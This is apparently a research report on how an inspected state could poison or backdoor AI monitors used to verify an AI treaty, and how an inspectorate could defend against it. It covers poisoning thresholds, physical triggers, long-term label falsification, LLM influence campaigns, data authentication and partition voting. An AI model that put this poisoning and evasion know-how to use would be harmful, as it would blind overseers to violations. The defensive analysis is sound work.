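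The backdoor survived the clean stages. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, it worked on 92.0% of test prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. It worked on 51.9% of prompts in the middle-sized model and 13.1% in the smallest. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try would be lower. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

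Some backdoors may need more than 250 documents. In this experiment, a poisoned share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. The 92.7% rate was for a trigger that could easily occur in a user's own request. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the backdoor worked on only 10.5% of prompts. In a single run with the rare string and 2,500 documents, it worked on 1.4%.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and others estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, according to Souly and colleagues. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on a page of the wider web has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which the paper describes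 as feasible with automation.

### Satellite images, sensors and physical triggers

Most poisoning research on images uses everyday photographs, but some uses satellite images. The review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes the first backdoors in models that classify satellite images. Researchers made these backdoors by adding a trigger to some training images and labelling them falsely. In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2024), Islam, Wu and colleagues did the same with images of fields, rivers, roads and buildings. Eight defences had difficulty detecting or removing the backdoor. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker controlled the whole training process, which an inspectorate would not allow.

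More recently, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OOBA*, built a backdoor for models that both locate and name objects. It makes such a model mark an object in the wrong place or give it the wrong name. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a poster at a conference on the nuclear test ban, lists data poisoning among four threats to the use of AI for reading satellite images.

A state that could not edit the inspectorate's images would need a trigger it could place in the real world. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that ordinary objects worn by people triggered backdoors in face recognition. But *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that backdoors became much less effective when the trigger's position or appearance changed. *BadDet+* (2026) also notes that earlier artificial triggers carried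 over poorly to real scenes.

Researchers have since reduced this problem. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger and trains the model on views of it from different angles, at different sizes and in different places. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) found photographs of people holding umbrellas over their heads and changed only the labels, so that the model would mistake such a person for a stop sign or fail to detect them at all. The backdoor worked in new videos with different lighting, angles and distances, and three defences failed to detect it.

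This resembles the skylights example, in which the images are genuine and the trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene. A roof seen from orbit varies less in size and angle than a person in the street, so a physical trigger might work more reliably on a roof.

There has been less work on sensors. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) says that researchers have studied the poisoning of industrial anomaly detectors much less than attacks on their inputs. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes a simulated backdoor in a model that identifies types of radio signal. Kimpson's experiment, included in the table for comparison, is still the closest to a data-centre monitor.

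| What the model examined | Poisoned data | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sounds | 48 of about 9,600 recordings (0.5%) | Mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars | Dahme |
| Everyday photographs | 1,779 of 118,287 images (1.5%) | Backdoor worked over 97% of the time | Zhao and colleagues |
| Radio signals | 5% of the training data | Backdoor worked about 95% of the time | *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* |
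| Satellite images | 10% of the training images, from a set of about 27,000 | Eight defences struggled | Islam and colleagues |
| Electric current of an AI chip | 18 of 358 five-second stretches (5%) | Missed one form of hidden training completely | Kimpson |

These percentages are far higher than 0.00016%, but the datasets are also far smaller. Zhao and colleagues report that their method needs more than 0.9% of the images, which is about 1,060 images in their dataset. An experiment with one dataset cannot show whether the threshold is a percentage or a fixed number of images.

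### From a web crawl to a treaty monitor

An inspectorate would probably train its monitor on a small, carefully chosen set of labelled images. *Safeguards Informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset* (2021), a poster from Sandia National Laboratories, describes plans for a million images of uranium containers, some real and some computer-generated. According to the poster, staging real scenes and having experts label images are both expensive, and expert labelling is prone to error. Images of whole facilities are even harder to collect because there are so few facilities. Avalos's (2023) slides on recognising uranium conversion plants show five sites, including one at Isfahan in Iran, and suggest methods that need fewer than ten images per label.

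A small dataset helps the attacker because each image has more influence. In a category of only nine images, one false image is 11% of the total. Prohibited sites would also be rare. Dahme relabelled about 26% of the trucks in the training data. If 100 of the inspectorate's 2,000 labelled images showed prohibited sites, the same fraction of those would be 26 images. The inspected state would also be much more likely to get its material into the dataset than someone planting text on the web, because the inspectorate may have no other source for pictures of that state's facilities.

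The inspectorate has the advantage that its dataset is small enough for people to check. If experts rechecked 300 of the 2,000 images at random, they would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one of the 26 false labels. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents. If experts rechecked 300 of those at random, they would have about a 0.05% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The inspectorate can also write the labels itself and record where each image came from, which nobody can do for most of the web.

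For these reasons, the number 250 is a poor guide to how many images it would take to poison a treaty monitor. In a dataset of 2,000 images, 250 false labels would be one in eight, and inspectors would probably notice. The more relevant finding is that adding clean data may not help if none of it shows the trigger. Inspectors could raise n in the formula by adding correctly labelled images of prohibited sites with skylights, but they would only know to do this if they already suspected that skylights were the trigger.

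Rechecking labels does not protect against correctly labelled images that mislead the model. A state that controls its own buildings could supply such images without tampering with the inspectorate's files, perhaps over many years.

The inspectorate's monitor also learns from data other than the inspectorate's own images. The camera-review software of Casado-Coscolla and colleagues builds on a general vision model, and a monitor that reads documents would probably use an existing language model. Lohn warns that poison in a ready-made model is even harder to find than poison in a dataset, because the developer may not release the training data. A backdoor can also survive retraining by the new owner. An attacker would have to poison the model without knowing whether the inspectorate would choose it, though there may be only a few likely candidates.

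There seems to be no published trial of poisoning on a safeguards dataset. The Sandia test altered only the images given to the model after training. A poisoning trial should be fairly cheap to run on a collection like Sandia's, where the correct labels would already be known. Researchers could add images with false labels, or misleading images with true labels, and count how many it takes to make the model fail and how many of them the inspectors notice.

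## Could a state shape a monitor's training data over many years?

A state that controls its own buildings could, in principle, spend years teaching an AI monitor to overlook a certain kind of site. It would not have to break into the inspectorate's computers or submit forged images, because every satellite image would be genuine. There is no known case of this. The argument that it could work rests on five claims:

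1. The state controls enough of the training data.
2. It knows years in advance what the inspectorate will use.
3. The effect survives retraining and new types of model.
4. The violation, when it comes, still looks like what the monitor has learned to overlook.
5. Nobody notices the plan or talks about it.

All five have to be true. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the plan would have a 17% chance of working.

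### Buildings and labels

The inspected state controls most of what foreign satellites photograph on its territory. It decides where a building goes and what its roof looks like, and its declarations often determine what the inspectorate believes the building is for. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, for example, states already describe each building on a nuclear site, including its use. An inspectorate that needed labels for thousands of images would be tempted to copy them from such declarations.

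A state could influence a model more by changing labels than by changing what the images show. A new roof changes one of many features in an image, and the model may not use that feature, whereas a changed label changes the answer the model learns to give. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) notes that existing backdoors triggered by physical objects relied on changed labels. The first such backdoors in satellite-image classifiers did too.

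Satellite images don't show whether the chips in a data hall are training models or serving them. Lohn thought swapping labels might be too easy to detect, but if a ministry declares "serving" for a hall that trains models, an expert who rechecks the image will find nothing wrong with the label.

Inspectors could still expose the false label by visiting the site. Suppose the state has 2,000 labelled sites and falsifies 50 more labels each year, while inspectors visit 20 randomly chosen sites a year. If a visit always reveals a site's true purpose, the state has about a 0.04% chance of escaping discovery for five years. If only one visit in ten does, the chance is 47%.

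The state could avoid this risk by using true labels. In the skylights example, it could add skylights to large data centres that really do only serve users. Images of these buildings would influence the model as much as falsely labelled ones if the buildings otherwise looked like prohibited sites, which they probably would from above. The drawback is that the state would need a real building for every example.

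### How many sites it would take

Suppose the inspectorate's dataset contains 100,000 labelled sites worldwide, 2,000 of them in the inspected state, and the state alters 50 of its own sites each year. After ten years it has altered 500, which is a quarter of its sites but only 0.5% of the dataset.

The table shows how long the state would need to match the amounts of false data in earlier experiments. That time depends on whether what matters is the number of false samples or their share of the dataset.

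| Experiment | False samples | Years to match the number | Years to match the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson, electric current of an AI chip | 18 (5%) | 0.4 | 100 |
| Dahme, traffic sounds | 48 (0.5%) | 1 | 10 |
| Souly and colleagues, text for the largest model | 250 (0.00016%) | 5 | under 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, everyday photographs (minimum) | about 1,060 (0.9%) | 21 | 18 |
| Islam and colleagues, satellite images | up to 2,700 (10%) | up to 54 | 200 |

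The state would run out of sites after 40 years, so the longest times in the table are impossible. The others range from a few months to two decades. The experiments used different kinds of data and models, so they can't narrow this range much. The dataset might also contain many images of each building, which would give the state more samples, though they would be nearly identical.

The number of foreign sites with the same appearance may matter more than either column. Suppose that 88% of foreign sites with both a large cooling plant and skylights are prohibited. If there are m of them, and the inspected state adds k similar sites labelled "permitted", a model that treats these sites as one group will give them a probability of being prohibited of

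0.88m / (m + k)

With k at 250, the probability is 25% if m is 100 and 70% if m is 1,000. It falls below one half with fewer than about 330 such foreign sites. Worldwide data therefore dilutes a common feature well but offers little protection against a rare one. However, analysts can more easily notice a rare feature if it suddenly appears on 250 sites in one country.

### What it would cost

Entering a false use in a declaration costs almost nothing. Changing buildings costs more, and the prices here are round-number assumptions:

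- Adding a visible feature to a building that the state is putting up anyway might cost $200,000. Fifty a year would cost $10 million, or $100 million over ten years.
- An empty decoy with a large cooling plant might cost $10 million, so ten years of decoys would cost $5 billion.
- A working 100 MW data centre might cost $1 billion before anyone installs the chips. Ten years of these would cost $500 billion.

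The 50,000 chips at the hypothetical 100 MW site would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 each. A government could afford to spend $100 million to protect them, but $5 billion of decoys would cost more than the chips themselves. The cheapest option is open only to a state that is already building 50 suitable sites a year, and few states would be.

Influencing text is much cheaper. 404 Media reported on invoices from 2026 totalling $1 million for a project to influence AI search results on Israel's behalf.

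### The Pravda network

The nearest real case also concerns text. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in many languages. Several research groups believe it is meant to influence language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*) and 6.3 million in 2025 (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026, *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*). *Link by link* (2025), from the British research institute ISD, gives a total of only about 6 million since 2014, so the two organisations probably count differently.

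Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's claims, or similar Russian ones, range from 5% to about 70%.

| Audit | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, early 2025 | Questions to ten chatbots about false claims from the network | Chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions put repeatedly to four chatbots, for 416 answers | 5% supported false claims; 8% cited the network |
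| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 20 typical users' questions to Claude about pro-Russian false claims | Three answers (15%) repeated the claims |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five models, for nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% agreed with Russian propaganda |
| GDI, October 2026 | Questions to two models on topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% of 256 answers repeated contested claims |

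The choice of questions probably explains much of this variation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises the first audit for using obscure questions, not publishing them all, and counting answers that warned the user a claim was false. In its own test, nearly all the citations of Pravda sites were in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories. The paper attributes these citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot searching the web finds mainly unreliable ones.

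The later audits fit this explanation. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) found even less propaganda in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine than in answers to questions based on Russian narratives. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026) chose topics that mainstream news had not covered, and found by far the highest rate. Its count includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%.

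These audits are weak evidence about training, because many of the chatbots searched the web while answering. A developer can block a website from search results, but removing something a model has already learned is much harder. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found about 40,000 of the Pravda network's English pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the training data for the model it examined, Llama 3.1, ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

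An inspectorate faces a data void whenever it trains a monitor on data about the inspected state's buildings. Thousands of newspapers write about Ukraine, but few people outside the state's government may know what goes on inside one of its data centres.

### Aiming at an unknown target

A state has to prepare its data before it knows which model will be trained on it. DFRLab's other tests show how easily such preparation can fail. One Russian operation had nearly 10,000 pages in the Common Crawl web archive, but DFRLab could not get Llama 3.1 to reproduce any of their content. A Chinese operation's articles never entered the archive because its pages loaded their text with a script that the archive's software did not run. Yet Llama 3.1 reproduced almost word for word a single article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which the archive had copied at least 17 times.

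An inspected state would have an easier target than these operations did. The agreement would specify which sites the state had to declare, and the state could expect the inspectorate to train on them. But the state would not know which images the inspectorate would select, which sites it would set aside for testing, or whether it would use the declared labels.

A state can also influence models without targeting them. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained an open model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese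 were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

They also found that, across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Good Authority describes a similar result from 38 countries with the newer model GPT-5.5. These comparisons show only correlation, but the training experiment supports a causal explanation. A state's share of the text can be especially large in languages with little other material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media at up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

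This is the best evidence that long-term control of a source affects models, and China controlled its press long before language models existed. But the effect is a general lean towards the government. A state planning a violation needs the monitor to miss a particular kind of site, and nobody has shown that control of a source can produce anything so precise by accident. A general lean would still be a problem for an inspectorate, because a monitor that had learned to treat most of a country's sites as harmless might miss the harmful ones.

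### Whether the effect would last

Inspectorates would replace their models often, and backdoors tend to fade as a model learns from new data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found this fading in three common kinds of backdoor. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that a defender can greatly weaken a backdoor by training the model further on a small amount of trusted data. The defender does not need to know how the attacker planted it.

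However, trusted data removes the fault only if the data contradicts what the model has learned. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), researchers planted faults with artificial triggers in an image model, then used clean data to train a second model from the first. The triggers worked almost perfectly on the first model and almost never on the second. A fault carried over only when the clean images also linked the triggering feature to the wrong answer.

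Skylights on real buildings would create such a link. If the inspectorate keeps its old images, it will train every new model on them, whatever the model's design. It could discard images after five years, which would limit the training data to 250 altered sites if the state altered 50 a year. But it would also lose scarce examples from unaltered sites.

Starting from a general vision model may help, because it has already learned from photographs of buildings in many countries. But the inspectorate still has to train it to distinguish permitted from prohibited sites, and the altered examples would enter at that stage. No experiment seems to have followed a physical feature like this through several generations of monitors.

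### Whether the violation would still match

Suppose the state starts adding skylights in 2027 and builds its secret site in 2037. The secret site has to look enough like the earlier ones for the monitor to treat it the same way. But data-centre design changes quickly, and by 2037 new chips may need different cooling or a different layout. The state could keep altering new buildings to match, but it would have to know several years ahead what its secret site would look like.

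The inspectorate might also change what it monitors. A blind spot in a satellite-image model does not help a state whose site appears in power readings or foreign chip records. The state cannot tell whether its plan has worked unless it gets a copy of the model, so the inspectorate should guard the model as carefully as its secret keys.

Human analysts would review the monitor's alarms, but a site in the monitor's blind spot would not trigger one. Analysts would find that site only if they also checked some of the sites the monitor had passed, or if a tip or another kind of data led them there.

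Some governments plan over decades, and nuclear weapons programmes have taken that long. The Soviet Union also falsified its whaling figures for more than twenty years. But each year's false figures hid that year's catch, so the officials benefited immediately. A government that altered buildings for ten years to shape a monitor's training data would get no benefit until the end, and it might have changed its plans or lost power by then.

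### Keeping the plan secret

Russia's efforts to influence language models soon became public. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign disinformation, exposed the Pravda network in 2024. The European Union sanctioned the company behind it in 2025.

According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), Bloomberg obtained 73 leaked internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents date from 2023 to 2026 and describe another Russian effort, "Project 2026", a plan to use websites to influence search engines and chatbots. One part called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. At least three sites imitating Wikipedia went online before their hosting company blocked them.

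DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the Pravda network, despite its exposure, still publishes in more than 80 languages on over 150 websites. An inspectorate could respond more effectively than the web's many developers, because it could delete the affected images and train a new monitor.

A state could probably alter buildings with fewer people knowing the purpose than false declarations would involve, since the staff at each falsely declared site would know what the site really did. A ministry could put skylights in a building standard, and the architects and builders would have no reason to ask why. Suppose that each person who knew the real reason had a 1 in 500 chance of revealing it each year. The plan would then have about an 82% chance of staying secret for ten years if ten people knew, and about a 14% chance if 100 did.

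### Experiments that would settle it

On present evidence, a precise blind spot prepared ten years ahead seems unlikely to work, mainly because the state would not know what model it was targeting and could not check the result. False labels that a state renews every year are a more realistic threat. They require few resources, and the state can update them as building designs change, but inspections could expose them.

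A poisoning trial that compared false labels with misleading true ones, and counted how many the inspectors noticed, would test part of this. Researchers could go further with archived satellite images of sites whose use is already known:

- **Number or share.** They could keep the number of altered sites at 250 while increasing the dataset from 10,000 sites to a million, and also vary how many foreign sites have the same feature.
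- **An unknown target.** One team would choose the alterations and hand them over. A second team would then choose the images and the model without knowing what the first had done.
- **Ten years of models.** The second team would train a new monitor for each year of the archive, using the types of model available at the time, and test every one on the same hidden sites.

The unknown-target test would be the most informative, because published attacks usually let the attacker choose or know much about the training. If the first team succeeded regularly with 50 sites a year, inspectorates would have to treat slow poisoning as a practical threat, and training separate models on data from different sources would become much more urgent. If it succeeded only when it knew the second team's choices, keeping those choices secret would be a large part of the defence.

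## How can data supplied by the inspected state be kept apart from independent data?

Inspectors could keep state-supplied data separate by using only their own instruments, but the IAEA often can't afford to. Tolk and Zendel explain that automated nuclear plants need expensive safeguards equipment inside their process areas, so the agency sometimes shares it with the operator or the state. Sharing can also give the agency data it could not easily collect itself and reduce inspectors' and technicians' radiation exposure. The agency's legal agreements also require it to make full use of a state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

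The IAEA mainly worries that sharing equipment with an operator would make its conclusions less independent. The operator might alter the data, or find the equipment easier to defeat after learning exactly how it performs. For example, if a motion sensor switches on a camera, an operator who can see the sensor's signal can work out how much movement is possible without triggering the camera. Authentication can also cost more than separate instruments would.

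Tolk and Zendel list the agency's rules for shared equipment as of 2009:

- A deputy director general has to approve each arrangement.
- The agency analyses the vulnerabilities of the equipment as the two sides will use it, on top of its usual analysis of the instrument.
- The equipment stays under seal, and the operator can't open it unless the IAEA is present.
- The IAEA approves and installs every software update.
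- The operator sees no measurements until it has made its declaration, and it may never see some of them.

If the equipment doesn't meet these requirements, the two sides have to agree on compensating measures. The agency can also use data from untrusted equipment, but only to check whether it is consistent with other evidence. Mangan, Sonnier and Drayer, in *Authentication of operator-designed monitoring systems*, suggest features that operators can design into their systems to make authentication easier. Adding these features later is expensive and may be impossible, according to Tolk and Zendel.

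### Declaring before seeing the measurement

Operators have to declare their power use before they see the inspectorate's reading, because they could otherwise exploit the error in every measurement. Suppose a site uses 100 MW and the inspectorate's meter, which is accurate to 5%, reads 96 MW. An operator that has seen the reading can declare 96 MW to match it and use the other 4 MW, enough for about 2,000 chips, for undeclared work. An operator that has to declare first can't do this safely, because it doesn't know whether the meter will read high or low. If it declares 96 MW and the meter reads 104 MW, the difference is too large for the meter's error to explain.

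Baldwin (2014), in *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, expects some friction over the rule that an operator can't base its declaration on the inspectorate's measurements. An operator packing used nuclear fuel for burial might want those measurements to work out, for example, how much heat a canister will have to withstand. It would still have to base its declaration on other information, such as the fuel's history in the reactor.

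Sharing the readings after each declaration is not entirely safe either. If the meter always reads 4% low, the operator will soon notice and can exploit the error next time. An AI monitor's results need the same protection, because an operator who saw them early could adjust its records until the alarm disappeared. To reassure an honest operator, the inspectorate could give it a commitment to the reading before the operator declares. The operator would then know that nobody had changed the reading afterwards to create a discrepancy.

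### Copying the operator's signal

Sandia and Euratom developed a small box that sits near the sensor, on the cable to the operator's computer. It copies the operator's data before the data reaches the computer, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectorate.

*Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, lists what operators and inspectors wanted from the device. Operators wanted a box that they could bypass at any time and that could not disturb their signal, even if the box lost power. Inspectors wanted a complete, exact and confidential copy of the signal, with enough context to interpret it.

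In bench tests, Sandia sent simulated instrument data through the box at various speeds and compared the copy with the original byte by byte. The box passed every test. The researchers identified a theoretical fault, in which drift between two clocks could make the box misread a bit and turn a P in a barcode into a Q, but they could not make this happen in several months of testing. Some types of connection can correct such errors, but the box can't take part in the correction because it must not send anything down the operator's line.

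The field trial ran from March to November 2015 at Springfields, a nuclear fuel factory in the United Kingdom. One box copied the output of a barcode scanner and another copied the output of a scale, both at the point where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the boxes copied 698 barcode readings and 663 weights, all of which matched the operator's records. Euratom considered the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

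This shows only that the boxes copied the data correctly. The scale sent its readings to a weighing terminal, and the box copied the terminal's output, so if someone had tampered with the scale, the inspectorate would have received an accurate, signed copy of a false weight. *An unattended verification station for UF cylinders* describes a station the IAEA has also explored, which measures the uranium in each cylinder independently. Thomas (2016) says in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* that the copying device should complement such instruments, not replace them. The device is most useful where a second instrument would not fit, such as on a crane.

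*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) reports that the trial also revealed practical faults. The box's clock reset whenever the power failed, and the box could not detect that someone had unplugged the operator's cable. It also needed a tamper-indicating enclosure to protect its keys. Sandia built a new version that addressed these problems, with parts costing about $370. In December 2016, Sandia was testing this version and talking to possible manufacturers. There seems to be no published trial of it since.

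An AI inspectorate could put similar boxes on a data centre's power meters and cooling controls. The operator could not then show inspectors readings that differed from the ones its own computers had received. But the readings would still be host-supplied, so inspectors could not treat them as independent.

### Labelling the source of every record

Keeping data apart is harder in machine learning, because once a model has learned from a mixed dataset, nobody can easily tell which records led to a particular answer. Before using an item for training, the inspectorate would therefore have to record where it came from, who had handled it and who had supplied its label. An image from an independent source can still have a label supplied by the inspected state, as the table shows.

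| Record | Who recorded it | Who labelled it | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image of a site that inspectors have visited | Foreign satellite company | Inspectorate | Training or testing |
| Satellite image of a site that nobody has visited | Foreign satellite company | Host, in its declaration | A claim to check |
| Power recording from the inspectorate's own chips | Inspectorate | Inspectorate | Training or testing |
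| Power recording from the inspectorate's sensor in the host's hall | Inspectorate | Host, which says what the chips were doing | A claim to check |
| Signed copy of the host's meter readings | Host's meter | Host | A claim to check |

To check a declaration, inspectors would use a monitor trained without that declaration to classify the site, then compare the result with what the state declared. A monitor trained on the declarations would tend to repeat them, so its agreement would be weak evidence that they were true.

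The inspectorate also has to protect its source labels. Dahme proposes combining the fingerprints of all the records and their labels into a single signed fingerprint. The training program would check this fingerprint first and would not start if any label had changed. This prevents later tampering but would not detect a label that was false when it arrived.

### A test set that the host never sees

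The inspectorate should keep some independently labelled sites out of training and use them only for testing. It also has to score prohibited sites separately, because they are rare.

A small test can reveal a large fault in a monitor. Suppose the test includes ten prohibited sites. A sound monitor that detects 90% of such sites will detect at least eight of the ten about 93% of the time. A monitor that misses half of all prohibited sites will detect at least eight only about 5% of the time.

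Inspectors could look for backdoors by adding possible triggers, such as skylights or unusual roof colours, to images of known prohibited sites and checking whether the monitor's output changed, though they could test only the triggers they thought of.

It may also be hard to keep the test secret. The host knows which of its sites inspectors have visited and could keep the misleading feature out of them. The inspectorate could choose its test sites at random from a larger set of visited sites and add sites from other countries. It should also reserve some of these sites for a final check, because developers who repeatedly use the same test to choose between models will gradually fit the monitor to it.

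### Training separate models

Another safeguard is to train a separate model on each source's data. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) calls this "source-based learning" and compares it to putting each source's data in its own sandbox. Inspectors could then look for sites that the model trained on independent data classifies as prohibited but the model trained on the host's labels classifies as permitted.

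Even honest sources will disagree, since data centres look different in hot and cold countries. Inspectors would need to know how much disagreement is normal. Suppose models trained on other states' labels differ from the independent model on 3% of sites, while the model trained on the inspected state's labels differs on 8%, nearly always by classifying a site as permitted. Inspectors would then know which sites to visit first, though the gap would not prove that the state had falsified its labels.

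### Partition voting

Inspectors can also combine separate models in a way that limits how much damage any one source can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Divide the training data into parts, using a rule that depends only on each record itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Have every model classify the new image, and accept the most common answer.

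Adding a false record changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, an attacker has to corrupt at least

(a − b) / 2

parts to change the result. Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a site is prohibited. Each vote that switches sides reduces the gap by two, so the attacker needs to corrupt about 30 parts. With exactly 30 the vote is tied, and the result depends on the rule for breaking ties. The guarantee holds whatever the false records contain, so inspectors do not need to know what the trigger of a backdoor looks like.

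If the inspectorate confines one state's data to 10 of the 100 parts, that state can switch at most ten of the models' votes. A site judged prohibited by 80 votes to 20 would still count as prohibited at 70 to 30, but a vote of 55 to 45 could become 45 to 55. The guarantee therefore protects only the sites on which the models mostly agree.

The false images must be confined, because if the inspectorate distributed 250 of them at random among the 100 parts, about 92 parts would receive at least one and the guarantee would be worthless. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by assigning whole contributors, rather than individual records, to groups, because one dishonest contributor can corrupt any number of its own records. In one experiment with 1,000 contributors in 500 groups, the vote was guaranteed to classify 81% of test images of handwritten digits correctly, even with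 100 dishonest contributors.

Voting may still help when the guarantee does not apply. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that manipulated 10% of the data used to teach a language model which answers people prefer. The attack tried to steer the model towards a chosen subject, such as Starbucks. It succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, but at most 3% of the time against a vote of 20 models.

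The method has other weaknesses under a treaty. Three allied states with ten parts each could together corrupt 30 parts. A state could also pass false data through a front company or a public map, and the inspectorate would put it in the wrong part. The method also guarantees only that false data has not changed the answer. The models may still all be wrong about a new type of data centre if none of them was trained on it.

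### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so it is usually less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. They also tried a version for when the images are trustworthy but the labels may not be. In that version, all the models share what a program has learned from the unlabelled images, and only the labels are divided among them.

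| Number of parts | Accuracy with everything divided | False images tolerated | Accuracy with only labels divided | False labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 9 | 91% | 25 |
| 250 | 56% | 5 | 90% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 45% | None | 89% | 392 |

A number counts as tolerated if at least half of the test images are certain to keep their correct classification. With everything divided into 1,000 parts, the models classify fewer than half of the test images correctly even without an attack.

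Dividing only the labels reduces accuracy far less than dividing the images too, and would suit satellite images from an independent company. However, it assumes the images are harmless. A state that put misleading features on real buildings would influence what all the models learned from the shared images.

Computing time is a smaller problem than the amount of data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used about 1.3 million images and made each model smaller as the number of models increased. Training 16 small models took 2.9 hours and training one large model took 5.3, though the small models together took several times as long to classify images. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest practical number of models by dividing the number of examples in the dataset by the number needed to learn the task.

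This would severely limit a treaty monitor. If an inspectorate had 2,000 labelled images, 100 of them showing prohibited sites, dividing them into 100 parts would leave each model with one image of a prohibited site on average. Dividing them into five parts would give each model about 20, but a vote of five models can tolerate at most two corrupted ones. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with models that classify items in a network. When an attacker could falsify both the labels and the links between items, the data could typically be divided into only about ten parts, with hardly any useful guarantee against even one false label or link.

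A cleverer voting method might not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is already close to the best possible defence if each model learns as much as possible from its data. The argument depends on a conjecture that nobody had proved at the time.

Even a few parts may give a stronger guarantee if the models trained on them are examined. The usual guarantee assumes that one false label is enough to corrupt a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. In an 8 to 2 vote, an attacker has to corrupt three models. If each can withstand 19 false labels, the attacker needs 60 false labels instead of three. On CIFAR-10, this method with 10 parts could guarantee protection against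 up to 26.5% more false labels, for the median test image, than the usual method with 1,000 parts. The main results are for an idealised, infinitely wide neural network. The method also would not help much against a state that had supplied all the labels in a part.

### Where the independent data would come from

Independent data is scarcest inside buildings, where inspectors most need it. They could buy the same types of chip as the host and run known training and serving jobs on them, as Gargiulo and Kulp did with a single H200. They can't do this for a whole data centre, but states on both sides of an agreement might let them supervise known jobs at some sites. When inspecting the host's data centres, they would depend on a few authenticated instruments to check the rest of the data.

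If the inspectorate discards all host-supplied data, its monitor will probably be less accurate on that state's buildings. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, offer a compromise, which gives each source a weight according to how closely it resembles a small trusted dataset. Their program chooses the weights αᵢ, which add up to 1, to minimise

sum of αᵢdᵢ + λ × √(sum of αᵢ²/mᵢ)

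Here mᵢ is the number of records from source i. The discrepancy dᵢ is the largest difference, across all models under consideration, between a model's error rates on that source and on the trusted data. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, the second favours using as many records as possible, and λ sets the balance. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than training on everything or only on the trusted data.

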